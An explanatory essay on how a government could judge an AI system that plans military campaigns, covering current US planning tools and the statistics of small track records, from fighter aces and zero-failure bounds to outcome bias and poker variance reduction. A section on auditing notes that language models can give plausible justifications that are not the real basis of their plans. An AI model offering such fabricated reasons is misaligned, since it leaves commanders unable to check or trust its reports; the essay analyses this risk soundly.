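# Establishing the track record of an AI strategist when wars are rare

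## What is an AI strategist, and why is it hard to prove one sound?

An AI strategist is an AI system that produces plans for whole military campaigns or wars. The term excludes systems that pick targets from drone footage or fly an aircraft. There is no public evidence that an AI strategist commands any armed force. The planning tools on trial or in service at the end of 2026 draft, summarise and compare material for human staffs, and a human commander decides. But those tools already do parts of a strategist's job, and a government whose AI seemed to plan better than its officers would need grounds for acting on the AI's plans.

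People usually trust a planner either because they have checked the reasoning (an audit) or because they have seen the planner do well before and expect it to do well again (a track record). Wars are too rare to provide much of a track record, and an AI system may plan in ways that people can't audit.

### Campaigns and how staffs plan them

Military writers divide war into three levels. At the tactical level, units fight, as when a company storms a bridge or a destroyer hunts a submarine. At the strategic level, governments decide what the war is for and what resources they will commit to it. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) describes national leaders at this level as orchestrating all the instruments of national power, including armed force. The operational level lies between these two. NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's keystone doctrine for joint operations, defines it as the level at which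 commanders plan, conduct and sustain campaigns and major operations in pursuit of strategic objectives. A campaign is a series of linked operations aimed at one such objective.

Theorists dispute whether the operational level, between tactics and strategy, is really distinct. The Australian Army Research Centre points out that Clausewitz and Jomini tied tactics directly to strategy, and that operational art emerged from the scale and complexity of the First World War. Either way, an army can win battles and still lose the war. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1-2* (1997) states that tactical success "does not of itself guarantee victory in war".

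Suppose a state wants to get its neighbour out of a coastal province it has seized. In NATO's vocabulary, the plan starts from an end state, the conditions under which the government would accept that the matter is over. The plan identifies the enemy's centre of gravity (the main source of its strength, perhaps the single port that supplies its garrison) and the decisive conditions that would give the attacker a marked advantage, such as control of the sea approaches. Lines of operation link those conditions to the objective. The plan must also provide for raising, moving and supplying the forces, ending the operation and bringing everyone home. Much of this rests on claims about cause and effect, such as "If the port closes, the garrison will run short in six weeks and its government will negotiate." Half of that claim is about how people will behave.

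Military staffs follow a fixed routine to reach a plan. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* lists these steps: initiate planning, analyse the mission, develop courses of action, analyse and wargame them, compare them, approve one, and write the plan or order. A course of action is one candidate plan put to the commander. For the occupied province, the candidates might be a blockade of the port, a landing beside it, or an advance inland to cut the railway. In the wargame, some officers play the enemy while the staff works through each candidate move by move, noting where it fails and what fallback it needs. The staff then compares the remaining candidates against set criteria (speed, expected losses, risk of a wider war), and the commander chooses one.

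The Sri Lanka Navy, whose doctrine follows much the same sequence, rates this wargaming as the most reliable way to understand a course of action short of carrying it out. The best evidence a staff normally has about its plan is therefore its officers' judgement about an imagined enemy. Once the commander has chosen the blockade, nobody learns how the landing would have gone.

### What AI does in planning at the end of 2026

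COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, automates the middle of that routine. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, gave a large language model (a system trained on text that answers in ordinary language) excerpts of doctrine and the details of a mission, and it generated courses of action. They tested this original design in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II.

In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. Its statement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes an experimental testbed meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, where leaders can draw on a shared map to show what they want. The programme manager, Amar Marathe, said, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI—we are arming them with it." The statement gives no measure of how good the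 resulting plans were.

Thunderforge serves higher headquarters and, of these projects, comes closest to doing an AI strategist's job. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose the company Scale AI to lead it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the toolkit would combine language models from Scale AI and Microsoft with Lattice, a data-sharing system built by the arms company Anduril. The first users were to be European Command and Indo-Pacific Command (which returned to its old name, Pacific Command, in 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted software that drafts operation plans, wargames courses of action automatically and compares their risks, and expected to use it first to develop campaigns and allocate resources across a theatre.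 The Unit nevertheless asked in its solicitation for speed "while maintaining rigor and human judgment", and Scale AI promises workflows "always under human oversight". Defense One (2025) reported that by May 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to combine Thunderforge with the AI tools it was already trying out in its Pacific Sentry exercise.

The performance figure in circulation comes from a vendor. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news notice about a Scale AI eBook, credits an unnamed "leading defense research organization" with finding that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the same eBook, applies the 36% to all "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is only one of seven planning steps. If it took a quarter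 of a staff's planning time (an illustrative assumption), a 36% cut there would shorten planning by 9%. Even a confirmed figure would show only how fast a staff finished its planning work and how reviewers rated it, not whether the campaign would have worked.

Smaller trials have the same limit. In an experiment published in Small Wars Journal (2026), fourteen students followed the standard procedure for mission analysis while two others used AI agents they had built on a Palantir platform. Because only one team used each method, nobody can separate the effect of the software from the talent of the people. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes Palantir demonstrations in which a chatbot proposes an airstrike, artillery or a ground team, and the options then go to a commander for approval.

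In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes how his team used language models in live campaign planning. They worked mostly on classified networks, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform for targeting and command data. When they asked for a framework that would define the command's roles and missions, the models produced tidy ones, but each failed in a different place, usually by subordinating one role to another. New frameworks took almost no effort to produce, so the planners generated several and studied where each failed. They concluded that the command had three roles that no single framework could accommodate, and recommended that the commander accept the inconsistency.

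Denzel counts that as a success for the tools, but he worries because he has also seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as if it could replace a decision. Staffs used to work for a long time to make a plan coherent, and that work forced planners to think about the hard parts. Coherence now takes little effort, so a well-ordered plan is weaker evidence that anyone has thought about it.

He also holds that no algorithm can set a campaign's priorities, because a commander asserts them and cannot find them in data. This is one planner's testimony, without measurements, but the argument does not depend on how capable the model is. A government chooses how many lives it will sacrifice to recover a province, and no track record could show that a machine had made that choice correctly. Given those priorities, a record might support the plan's causal claims, such as the planner's prediction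 of what closing the port would do.

### What it means that nobody can audit a plan

An audit checks the reasoning behind a plan, whatever the result. It can catch a false assumption, a missing alternative or a step that does not follow, but it cannot prove the plan sound. Denzel notes that the central judgements in a campaign "cannot be proven correct in advance", and this is true of human plans as well. When people say that nobody can audit an AI system's plan, they may be describing any of three different situations.

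The plan may be too complex to check. Suppose the system prefers the blockade because of the combined effect of several hundred interactions among weather, shipping, ammunition and morale. Officers could examine every interaction, agree with each, and still not know whether together they favor the blockade. More time and staff would not help much. A simplified version might help, but the officers would then have checked a simpler plan than the one their forces will carry out.

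In other cases, the staff could check the plan, but not quickly enough. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, write for Scale AI that planning agents "will be designed to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight". This is still only an aim, and the source is again a vendor. Assume, for illustration, 3,000 runs and ten minutes to review each. The review would take 500 hours, or about 36 hours for each member of a fourteen-person staff. They could finish it in a week in peacetime, but in a war where the plan is out of date by morning, they would finish too late for it to be useful. So a system's peacetime plan may pass a check that the staff would have no time to repeat when the system revises the plan on the third day of fighting. The staff would also be tempted to check less carefully, since careful checking takes up the time that the software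 saved.

In the third and most awkward situation, a plan comes with short, clear, checkable reasons that may not be the reasons that produced it. A language model writes its justification as it writes everything else, by generating plausible text, with no guarantee that the text reflects the computation behind the choice. An April 2025 report on AI for military decision-making from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists "fabricating justifications" among the ways language models mislead users, along with making confident errors and making people more willing to accept bad advice.

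Auditors can check a mathematical proof without knowing who or what produced it. To judge a campaign plan, they also need to know that the planner weighed the alternatives and left out nothing that counted against its choice. Those are facts about how the plan came about, and auditors can't learn them from an invented justification, however long they study it.

Human commanders rationalise too, but colleagues can question them, and armies have long experience of how officers go wrong. Some writers, including Hill and Blair, argue that trust in a machine doesn't require explanation. If they are right, that trust must rest entirely on the machine's track record.

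### Why a track record is hard to build

Some military AI is easy to test. Project Maven began in 2017 with models that sifted drone video and flagged objects for analysts. To test such an image classifier, engineers collect pictures, have people label them, keep some out of the training data and count the classifier's mistakes on those. Suppose it gets 500 of 10,000 held-back pictures wrong. The error rate is 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4.6% to 5.4%. Engineers can measure this without understanding how the classifier works internally. The estimate holds only while pictures in the field resemble those in the test, and CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail when the setting shifts. Even then, engineers can collect new pictures and run the test again.

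Campaign plans are hard to grade because people can't agree in advance that a blockade, for example, is the right plan, the way they can agree on whether a picture contains a tank. A war shows only how the plan the commander chose turned out, and luck affects that result.

Such verdicts are also few. Maven helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in testimony to Congress (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The campaign therefore provides thousands of cases for judging a targeting tool but only one for judging a campaign plan. CSET makes the more general point that data about war is limited, which may limit what an AI system can predict about it.

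Simulation could supply thousands of cases if it modeled war accurately. COA-GPT's early test in StarCraft II shows the difficulty, since a course of action that wins there has been shown to work only under a game designer's rules about movement, damage and the enemy. Professional models are far more careful, but CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which it says accurate models and direct observations are lacking. A simulation can therefore predict when a garrison will run out of fuel more reliably than whether its government will then negotiate.

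Opponents also study the systems a military uses. In September 2026, analysts on ChinaTalk's podcast *WarTalk* discussed a US drone that Iran had recovered from the Gulf, and American missiles that had failed to explode, as intelligence windfalls for Beijing. A planning system's habits may similarly show in the operations it plans. An enemy who has learned these habits can prepare for them, and the system's earlier successes will then overstate how well it would do against that enemy.

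War also changes after a planner has built its record. Stanley told Congress that Ukraine now produces millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000, and that firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone is "a losing equation". A planner's success when air attack was expensive is little evidence of how it would perform in a war where air attack is cheap. The planner itself can change too. The Army built COA-GPT so that researchers can easily swap its components, so the system in use may not be the one that earned the good record.

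CSET's advice to commanders is to fix in advance when and where a staff may use such a system, to qualify its operators, to recertify units regularly with performance data, and to log every failure. That suits a tool which does one bounded job many times over. For campaign planning the performance data is exactly what is missing, and substitutes have to come from elsewhere:

- the few real campaigns;
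- expert review of plans, apart from their results;
- simulations, meaning computer models of how forces move, fight and are lost;
- wargames, in which players' decisions shape events in a constructed scenario;
- historical replays, where the system plans a past war using only what was known at the time;
- live exercises;
- limited operations at low stakes;
- scored forecasts, such as an 80% chance that the port is closed by day ten.

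Combining sources of evidence strengthens the case for a strategist only to the extent that their errors are independent. A simulation and a wargame built on the same mistaken picture of the enemy count as only one piece of evidence.

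## How much can a handful of campaigns show?

During the Second World War, the story goes, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in every hundred, counting as great any general who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that the opposing forces in most theatres were about equally strong, so a general's chance of winning any one battle was about 1/2. The chance of winning five in a row was therefore (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, which is also about three in every hundred.

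Hunter's *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* gives the fullest wording of the conversation. The statistician W. Edwards Deming had taken it from John Keegan's *The Face of Battle*, and Keegan presents it only as a story, so it may never have happened. Even so, the arithmetic shows that chance alone would produce about as many "great" generals as Groves counted, though it doesn't prove that generals lack skill. The same objection would apply to an AI strategist whose only evidence of skill was five victories.

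### The luck of the aces

Fighter pilots, unlike most soldiers, fight a long series of comparable contests. *Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, applies Fermi's argument to the records of 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. The German air service credited these pilots with 6,759 victories, while 810 of them died in action, died of wounds or became prisoners. The pilots therefore lost 10.7% of the 7,569 fights that ended in either a credited victory or one of those defeats.

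Suppose every pilot had exactly that chance of losing each fight. The probability that a given pilot would win 80 in a row, matching the number of victories Manfred von Richthofen, the Red Baron, had when he died, would then be 0.893^80, or about 1 in 8,500. But there were 2,894 pilots, and the chance that at least one of them would manage it was 29%. A record like Richthofen's could therefore quite easily have appeared even if all the pilots were identical.

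The pilots were not in fact identical. They lost about 25% of their first recorded fights, 14% of their second and 7% of their fifth, and after about ten fights the rate settled near 3%. Either the weaker pilots died early or the survivors learned, and Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that nobody can separate the two effects in these data. They assume that each pilot's defeat rate never changed, estimate the spread of rates across the air force that best explains the record, and use it to estimate each pilot's skill. Richthofen, who had the highest score of the war, lost one fight in 81, a raw rate of 1.2%. Because rates that low seem to have been rare, their best estimate of his true rate is 2.5%, which probably puts him in about the top 27% of pilots by skill.

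That figure assumes pilots did not learn from experience. If they did, they differed even less in inborn ability, and Richthofen was less special than estimated. But someone choosing a pilot for tomorrow's mission wouldn't care whether his skill was inborn or learned, and a man with 79 fights behind him may well have been much better than a novice. The scores are also unreliable. Historians have found cases where the Germans credited three victories when the Allies had lost only one or two aircraft, and rank sometimes decided which of two claimants got the credit.

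Simkin and Roychowdhury had thousands of careers to compare, some with dozens of fights. Nobody will have nearly that much data on AI strategists.

### What a winning run rules out

Suppose an AI strategist fails in each campaign with probability p, and that each result is independent of the others. It wins n campaigns in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The zero-failure bound is the highest p at which a clean run of n would still happen 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

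p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Campaigns won, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five straight wins are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a strategist that loses 45% of its campaigns. Lowering this upper bound on the loss rate to 5% takes 59 wins without a loss. For long runs of n wins, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many wins.

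The 95% means that a strategist whose failure rate was exactly at the bound would produce such a run one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires first stating how likely each rate seemed before the campaigns began.

The bound applies only to perfect records, and a strategist could lose some campaigns and still be better than the alternative. So suppose a ministry wants to tell a strategist that wins 70% of its campaigns from one that wins 50%. It will accept a 5% risk of being fooled by a lucky 50% winner, and it wants an 80% chance of recognising a true 70% winner. The usual approximation for the number of campaigns is

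n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5,

or 37 campaigns, of which the strategist must win at least 24. If the ministry has only five campaigns to go on, the strategist must win all five to pass, because a 50% winner takes four or more of them 19% of the time. A true 70% winner wins all five only 17% of the time, so the ministry would turn away about five good strategists in every six.

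The number of campaigns needed depends heavily on how much better the strategist is. Eight are enough to distinguish a strategist that wins 90% of the time from one that wins 50%, but distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% takes about 153. A short record can therefore reveal an exceptional strategist, but not one that is only somewhat better than the existing staff, even though such a strategist would be well worth having.

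### What people believed before the first campaign

These tests leave out everything else people know about the system. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior (a belief held before the results arrive), then adjusts the prior according to how well each hypothesis predicted the results.

Suppose the strategist wins either 80% or 50% of its campaigns. An 80% winner takes five in a row with probability 0.8^5, about 0.328, and a 50% winner does so with probability 0.5^5, about 0.031. Five straight wins are therefore about 10.5 times as likely from the better strategist. If the ministry initially gave the strategist a 10% chance of being the 80% winner, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 10.5 gives about 1.17 to 1, a probability of 54%.

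That is a large change from five results, but it leaves the ministry with only a 54% chance that it has found a good strategist, and a 66% chance that the next campaign succeeds. If the sixth campaign fails, the chance that the strategist is good drops to 32%. A ministry that started at 1 in 100 would have reached only about 10% after the five wins.

Developers usually try many versions of a system before presenting one, which makes a winning record weaker evidence of skill. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate strategists in five contests each and reports only the most successful. If every candidate had a 50% chance of winning each contest, the probability that at least one would win all five is 96%. If one of the 100 instead had an 80% chance, the probability would be 97%. A perfect record is almost certain either way, so reporting one is hardly any evidence that the developer has a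 good system.

Five wins may still be some evidence that the winner is good. If each candidate had a 1 in 10 chance of being good, a five-time winner would have a 54% chance, no matter how many others had competed. But developers can easily produce a hundred variants by changing the instructions or the training, which is no reason to think that ten of them are good. If only one of the hundred were good, about three of the 50% winners would win all five contests by luck, while the good one would do so a third of the time, so a five-time winner would be the good one only about 10% of the time. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the aces. Any named pilot had a 1 in 8,500 chance of reaching 80 victories, but the chance that someone in the air force would do so was close to 1 in 3. A buyer therefore needs to know how many candidates the developer tried and how all of them did.

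Much now depends on the prior, and people rarely have good grounds for choosing one. Engineers who certify safety software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor, regularly face this problem. One method they use is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies within each of a few ranges. Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

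Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much extra testing this caution requires. They want to establish a probability of about 99% that a piece of software will handle its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next m demands succeed after k straight successes is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). With k = 4,602 and m = 46, that is 4,603/4,649, or 99.0%, so 4,602 trials without failure are enough.

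An assessor might instead keep only part of the uniform prior. She divides the possible failure rates into three ranges: up to one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. She gives each range the probability it has under the uniform prior, but assumes nothing about how probability is spread within it. The software then needs 46,861 trials without failure, about ten times more than with the full uniform prior.

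The most pessimistic prior puts weight on software that is just good enough to have passed the test but still likely to fail soon. It doesn't favour hopeless software, because the successes would already have ruled that out. The same applies to campaigns. Suppose an assessor will commit to only one belief, a 1 in 10 chance that the strategist wins at least 80% of the time. After five wins, the worst prior that fits this belief puts the other 90% of the probability on a win rate of 55%, and the chance of a sixth win is 65%. A uniform prior gives 6/7, or 86%, for the same five wins, so the difference comes entirely from the assumptions.

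A single failure raises the total number of trials needed from 4,602 to 9,229 under the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 under the conservative one. For some prior beliefs, no number of later successes can establish the claim after one failure. Salako and Muhammad also acknowledge that proving extremely high reliability is often infeasible, and that conservative inference can do it only with prior beliefs that strongly influence the result. With five campaigns instead of 46,861 trials, nearly all the confidence would have to come from those prior beliefs.

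### Easy wars and strong armies

All these calculations assume that one campaign's result does not affect the odds in the next. But a strategist's campaigns are likely to share an army, an intelligence service, a set of allies and perhaps an enemy.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens when an assessor doubts that trials are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance that one failure follows another. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. In one of their examples, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a piece of software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to be sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every success adds to her confidence if she assumes the trials are independent, but if she allows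 for some chance of clustering, her confidence rises, peaks, and then falls as the successes continue.

The fall makes sense because an endless run of successes could have other explanations. The tests may have been too easy, or whoever checked the results may have missed the failures. In either case the run would stay perfect however long it went on, while software with even a small failure rate should eventually fail. The exception is software simple enough that it may have no faults, since a faultless program would also produce a perfect run, but nobody could reasonably claim that a campaign planner is that simple.

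The same effect appears with the two strategists from before. Assume, for illustration, a 20% chance that every enemy in the record was so weak that any competent staff would have beaten it. Five wins then favour the 80% winner by only (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.328)/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.031), or about 2 to 1, and the ministry's probability that it has the better strategist rises from 10% to 19% instead of 54%. Ten wins are even weaker evidence. They would favour the better strategist by 110 to 1 if the campaigns were independent, but with the doubt about weak enemies they do so by only 1.4 to 1, and the probability is only 14%.

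Material strength also wins wars, and weak enemies are one case of this wider problem. Fermi could treat battles as coin tosses only because he assumed the two sides were about equal. The German pilots were not evenly matched with their opponents, and Simkin and Roychowdhury list several reasons why the Germans' victories so outnumbered their defeats. The aces flew fighters, often against less well-armed aircraft. They also fought mostly behind their own lines, where a German whose aircraft was hit could land safely but an Allied pilot would be captured. The Germans may also simply have been better. Simkin and Roychowdhury didn't have to decide between these explanations, because they were comparing German pilots with one another, and all of them had the same advantages.

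Comparing an AI strategist directly with another planner would require both to command the same forces against the same enemy, but a war is fought only once. A ministry can instead ask how likely an ordinary staff would have been to win. Suppose a powerful coalition would win 90% of its campaigns with an ordinary staff and 98% with a superb strategist. Five wins would favour the view that the AI is superb by (0.98/0.90)^5, or about 1.5 to 1, which would raise a prior probability of 10% to only 15%. Even if a superb strategist were certain to win every campaign, the ratio would be only 1.7 to 1. If a weak state would win 20% of its campaigns with an ordinary staff and 40% with a superb strategist, five wins would favour the same view by 32 to 1 and raise the 10% prior to 78%.

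Victories by the weaker side would therefore be much stronger evidence of a strategist's skill, but they will be scarce. Governments tend to start wars they expect to win. The armed forces most likely to build an AI strategist are also among the richest and best equipped, so its early victories would probably be over weaker opponents and thus less informative.

### How many wars there are, and how large they get

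The list scholars most often use, Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816*, contains 95 wars between recognised states from 1816 to 2007, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, calculates that a new one began every 1.91 years on average. An AI strategist that had planned for one side in every one of these wars would have needed about 71 years to collect 37 results, and about 113 years to collect 59. By then the oldest results would have concerned weapons and enemies that no longer existed.

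Fighting between states has recently become more common. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts eight such conflicts in 2025, up from four in 2024. Its figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which includes much smaller clashes, so they don't extend the list of 95. Even if the rate of full-scale wars doubled, it would take 35 years for 37 of them to occur.

Analysts could get more cases by splitting each war into its campaigns, but campaigns in the same war share an enemy and a balance of forces, so each adds much less evidence than a separate war would. They could also include civil wars. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) report 191 civil wars since 1946, compared with 38 wars between states, in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. But civil wars have different causes and are typically smaller, and a planner that is good at fighting guerrillas may not be good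 at fighting a navy.

Historians also sometimes disagree about what happened in past wars. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, applied the Correlates of War project's own rules to its list of 95 wars and found that more than 30% needed a correction to at least one basic entry: whether the war took place, who fought, who started it or how it ended. Errors about the outcome directly weaken a track record. If one verdict in ten were wrong (an illustrative figure), five recorded wins would favour the 80% winner by about 7 to 1 instead of 10.5 to 1.

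Counting wins also treats all wars as equal, though they differ greatly in scale. The median war on the list killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16,634,907, more than 2,000 times as many and nearly five times the total for all 38 interstate wars since 1946.

Clauset finds that the sizes of wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53), so the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls as x^(−0.53). A war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53 ≈ 3.4), so each tenfold step up in size adds roughly three times as many expected deaths as the step below. The few largest wars therefore account for most of the expected deaths, and a short record will probably contain none of them. Five wars drawn at random, with replacement, from the 95 in the data would have a 95%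 chance of missing the Second World War.

The absence of a great war since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk of war has fallen. Clauset counts a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter by size. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8. The difference could be due to chance rather than to alliances, trade or democracy, which many people credit for it. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful. He estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could distinguish it from chance by the usual statistical standard.

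With only 95 wars, his test is weak, so he doesn't conclude that nothing has changed. He also notes substantial evidence from other research that particular mechanisms, such as alliances, make war less likely. Researchers can study how an alliance deters an attack without waiting a century for results, but if nobody can audit a planner's reasoning, they have to wait.

Large wars also tend to start smaller. Clauset and colleagues measured how much battle deaths rose or fell from one year of a war to the next. In civil wars, where they had the most data, deaths were about as likely to grow tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to shrink by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but they found that wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. The evidence on wars between states is thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars. If the finding is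 right, a campaign that ended quickly and with few deaths may have come close to becoming a much worse war, but the record would still count it as a win.

Suppose a strategist's plans save 2,000 lives in each of 99 campaigns out of 100, but in the remaining one turn a limited war into a general war that kills an extra million people. On average, its plans cause about 8,000 more deaths per campaign than they prevent. Yet there is a 90% chance (0.99^10) that its first ten campaigns include no such disaster, in which case its record would show ten victories and 20,000 lives saved.

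## Can a plan be judged apart from its outcome?

A campaign has one result, but its planner makes hundreds of decisions, such as which port to blockade, when to start and how many ships to hold back. If experts could grade those decisions on what the planner knew at the time, one campaign would provide many pieces of evidence. The grades would not be independent, since one mistaken belief about the enemy can spoil a dozen decisions, but together they would still be much stronger evidence than a single win. Graders might also catch dangers that don't show up in a short list of victories. For example, they could mark down a plan that carried a 1% risk of general war, even if that war never came.

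All this depends on whether graders can tell a good decision from a lucky one.

### How results colour judgement

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result when the result was partly luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

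The students had all the relevant information the physician had, so they could learn nothing from the result about how well he had decided. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken results into account. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had taken them into account anyway. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found that results affected the ratings.

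The fifth experiment comes closest to choosing a strategist. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student make choices for them. That student had twice picked a deck of cards to draw from, and a red card paid both of them $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was less than half red, but not after a red card, so the student who lost had decided better than the one who won. Even so, after two wins, 13 people became more willing to let the student decide and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

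Baron and Hershey explain that people may properly consider results when they don't know what the decision-maker knew, because a good result is some evidence that the decision-maker knew something useful. Results matter most when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Similarly, an AI strategist's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The less graders can learn about its reasoning, the more they can justifiably rely on its results, but wars are too rare to provide enough of them.

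### What a critic has to know

In *On War*, Clausewitz sets out a method for judging commanders. The critic first establishes the facts, then traces effects to their causes, and finally asks whether the commander's means suited his purpose and whether better ones existed. Clausewitz warns against reasoning backwards from the result. If a general divides his army and loses, the critic still has to show that dividing it caused the defeat.

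His main example is Napoleon Bonaparte's campaign of 1797. Bonaparte pushed an outnumbered Austrian army back from the river Tagliamento and followed it over the Alps towards Vienna. From Bonaparte's position this was right, because it opened the way to join the French armies on the Rhine. But the government in Paris could know that those armies would not move for six weeks. In that time the Austrians could have brought troops from the Rhine and destroyed him, so from the government's position the advance was extremely dangerous. However, the Austrians had no reserves in front of Vienna, so threatening the city was a good plan if they would accept peace to save it.

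Clausewitz's verdict changes twice, although Bonaparte's actions stay the same. The last verdict depends on what the Austrian government would have done if Bonaparte had pressed on, which nobody observed because both sides made peace.

Clausewitz adds that nobody can fairly criticize a plan without proposing a better one, which takes imagination as well as knowledge. In 1796 Bonaparte gave up his siege of Mantua to attack the army coming to relieve it. He won brilliantly, and critics admired him without reservation. But he had to abandon his siege guns, and Mantua, which would soon have fallen, held out for six more months. Clausewitz thinks Bonaparte could have stayed behind fortified lines around the town, where his 40,000 men would have had little to fear from 50,000 attackers. Generals had often done this successfully a century earlier, but it had gone out of fashion and no critic had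 considered it. Clausewitz doesn't claim to have proved this plan better, but he argues that critics should have compared the two.

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts (2000) answers ten critiques of the idea that strategy can work, but concludes that the prospects for successfully implementing any particular strategy are weak at best. If he is right, results rarely reveal whether a strategy was sound, because so much else affects them. Suppose sound strategies succeed 40% of the time and unsound ones 30%. A success would then favour the view that the strategy was sound by only 4 to 3.

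### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker players also have to separate skill from luck, and researchers have found a way to do it numerically. In one match, professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by a margin that poker players consider huge. The result was still only on the edge of statistical significance, because luck with the cards swings each hand so widely. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, devised a method that removes much of this luck. To score a program, it works as follows:

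1. Start from the chips the program won or lost in the hand.
2. For each card dealt, estimate how good the program's position was after that card, and how good it would have been on average over all the cards that could have come. Add the average and subtract the actual value, so that a lucky card lowers the score.
3. Do the same for the program's own random choices. Good players bluff unpredictably, and the program's designers know the exact odds with which it does so.
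4. Average over all the private cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely it was to have bet as it did with each. The opponent couldn't see its cards and would have acted in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the cards in the deck would put the program in a position worth 60 chips and half in one worth −40, for an average of 10. A good card comes and the program wins 70 chips. The correction is 10 − 60 = −50, so the program scores 20. If a bad card had come and the program had lost 45 chips, the correction would have been 10 − (−40) = 50, for a score of 5. The correction shrinks the gap between the two results from 115 chips to 15. Because the two corrections are equally likely, they cancel out over many hands and the average score is still right, even if the value estimates (60 and −40) are poor. Poor estimates do remove less of the luck.

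In tests on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips per hand to 8. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so they needed about a tenth as many. Better estimates reduce the number further. *DeepStack* (2017) tested a program of that name against 33 professionals and cut the standard deviation by 85%, equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. In *PokerSkill* (2026), which applies the method to language models, 5,000 hands were as informative as about 150,000 without it.

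The method can reverse the apparent result. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) notes that the program Pluribus lost chips overall in an experiment against five humans at a time, yet AIVAT showed that it played better than they did.

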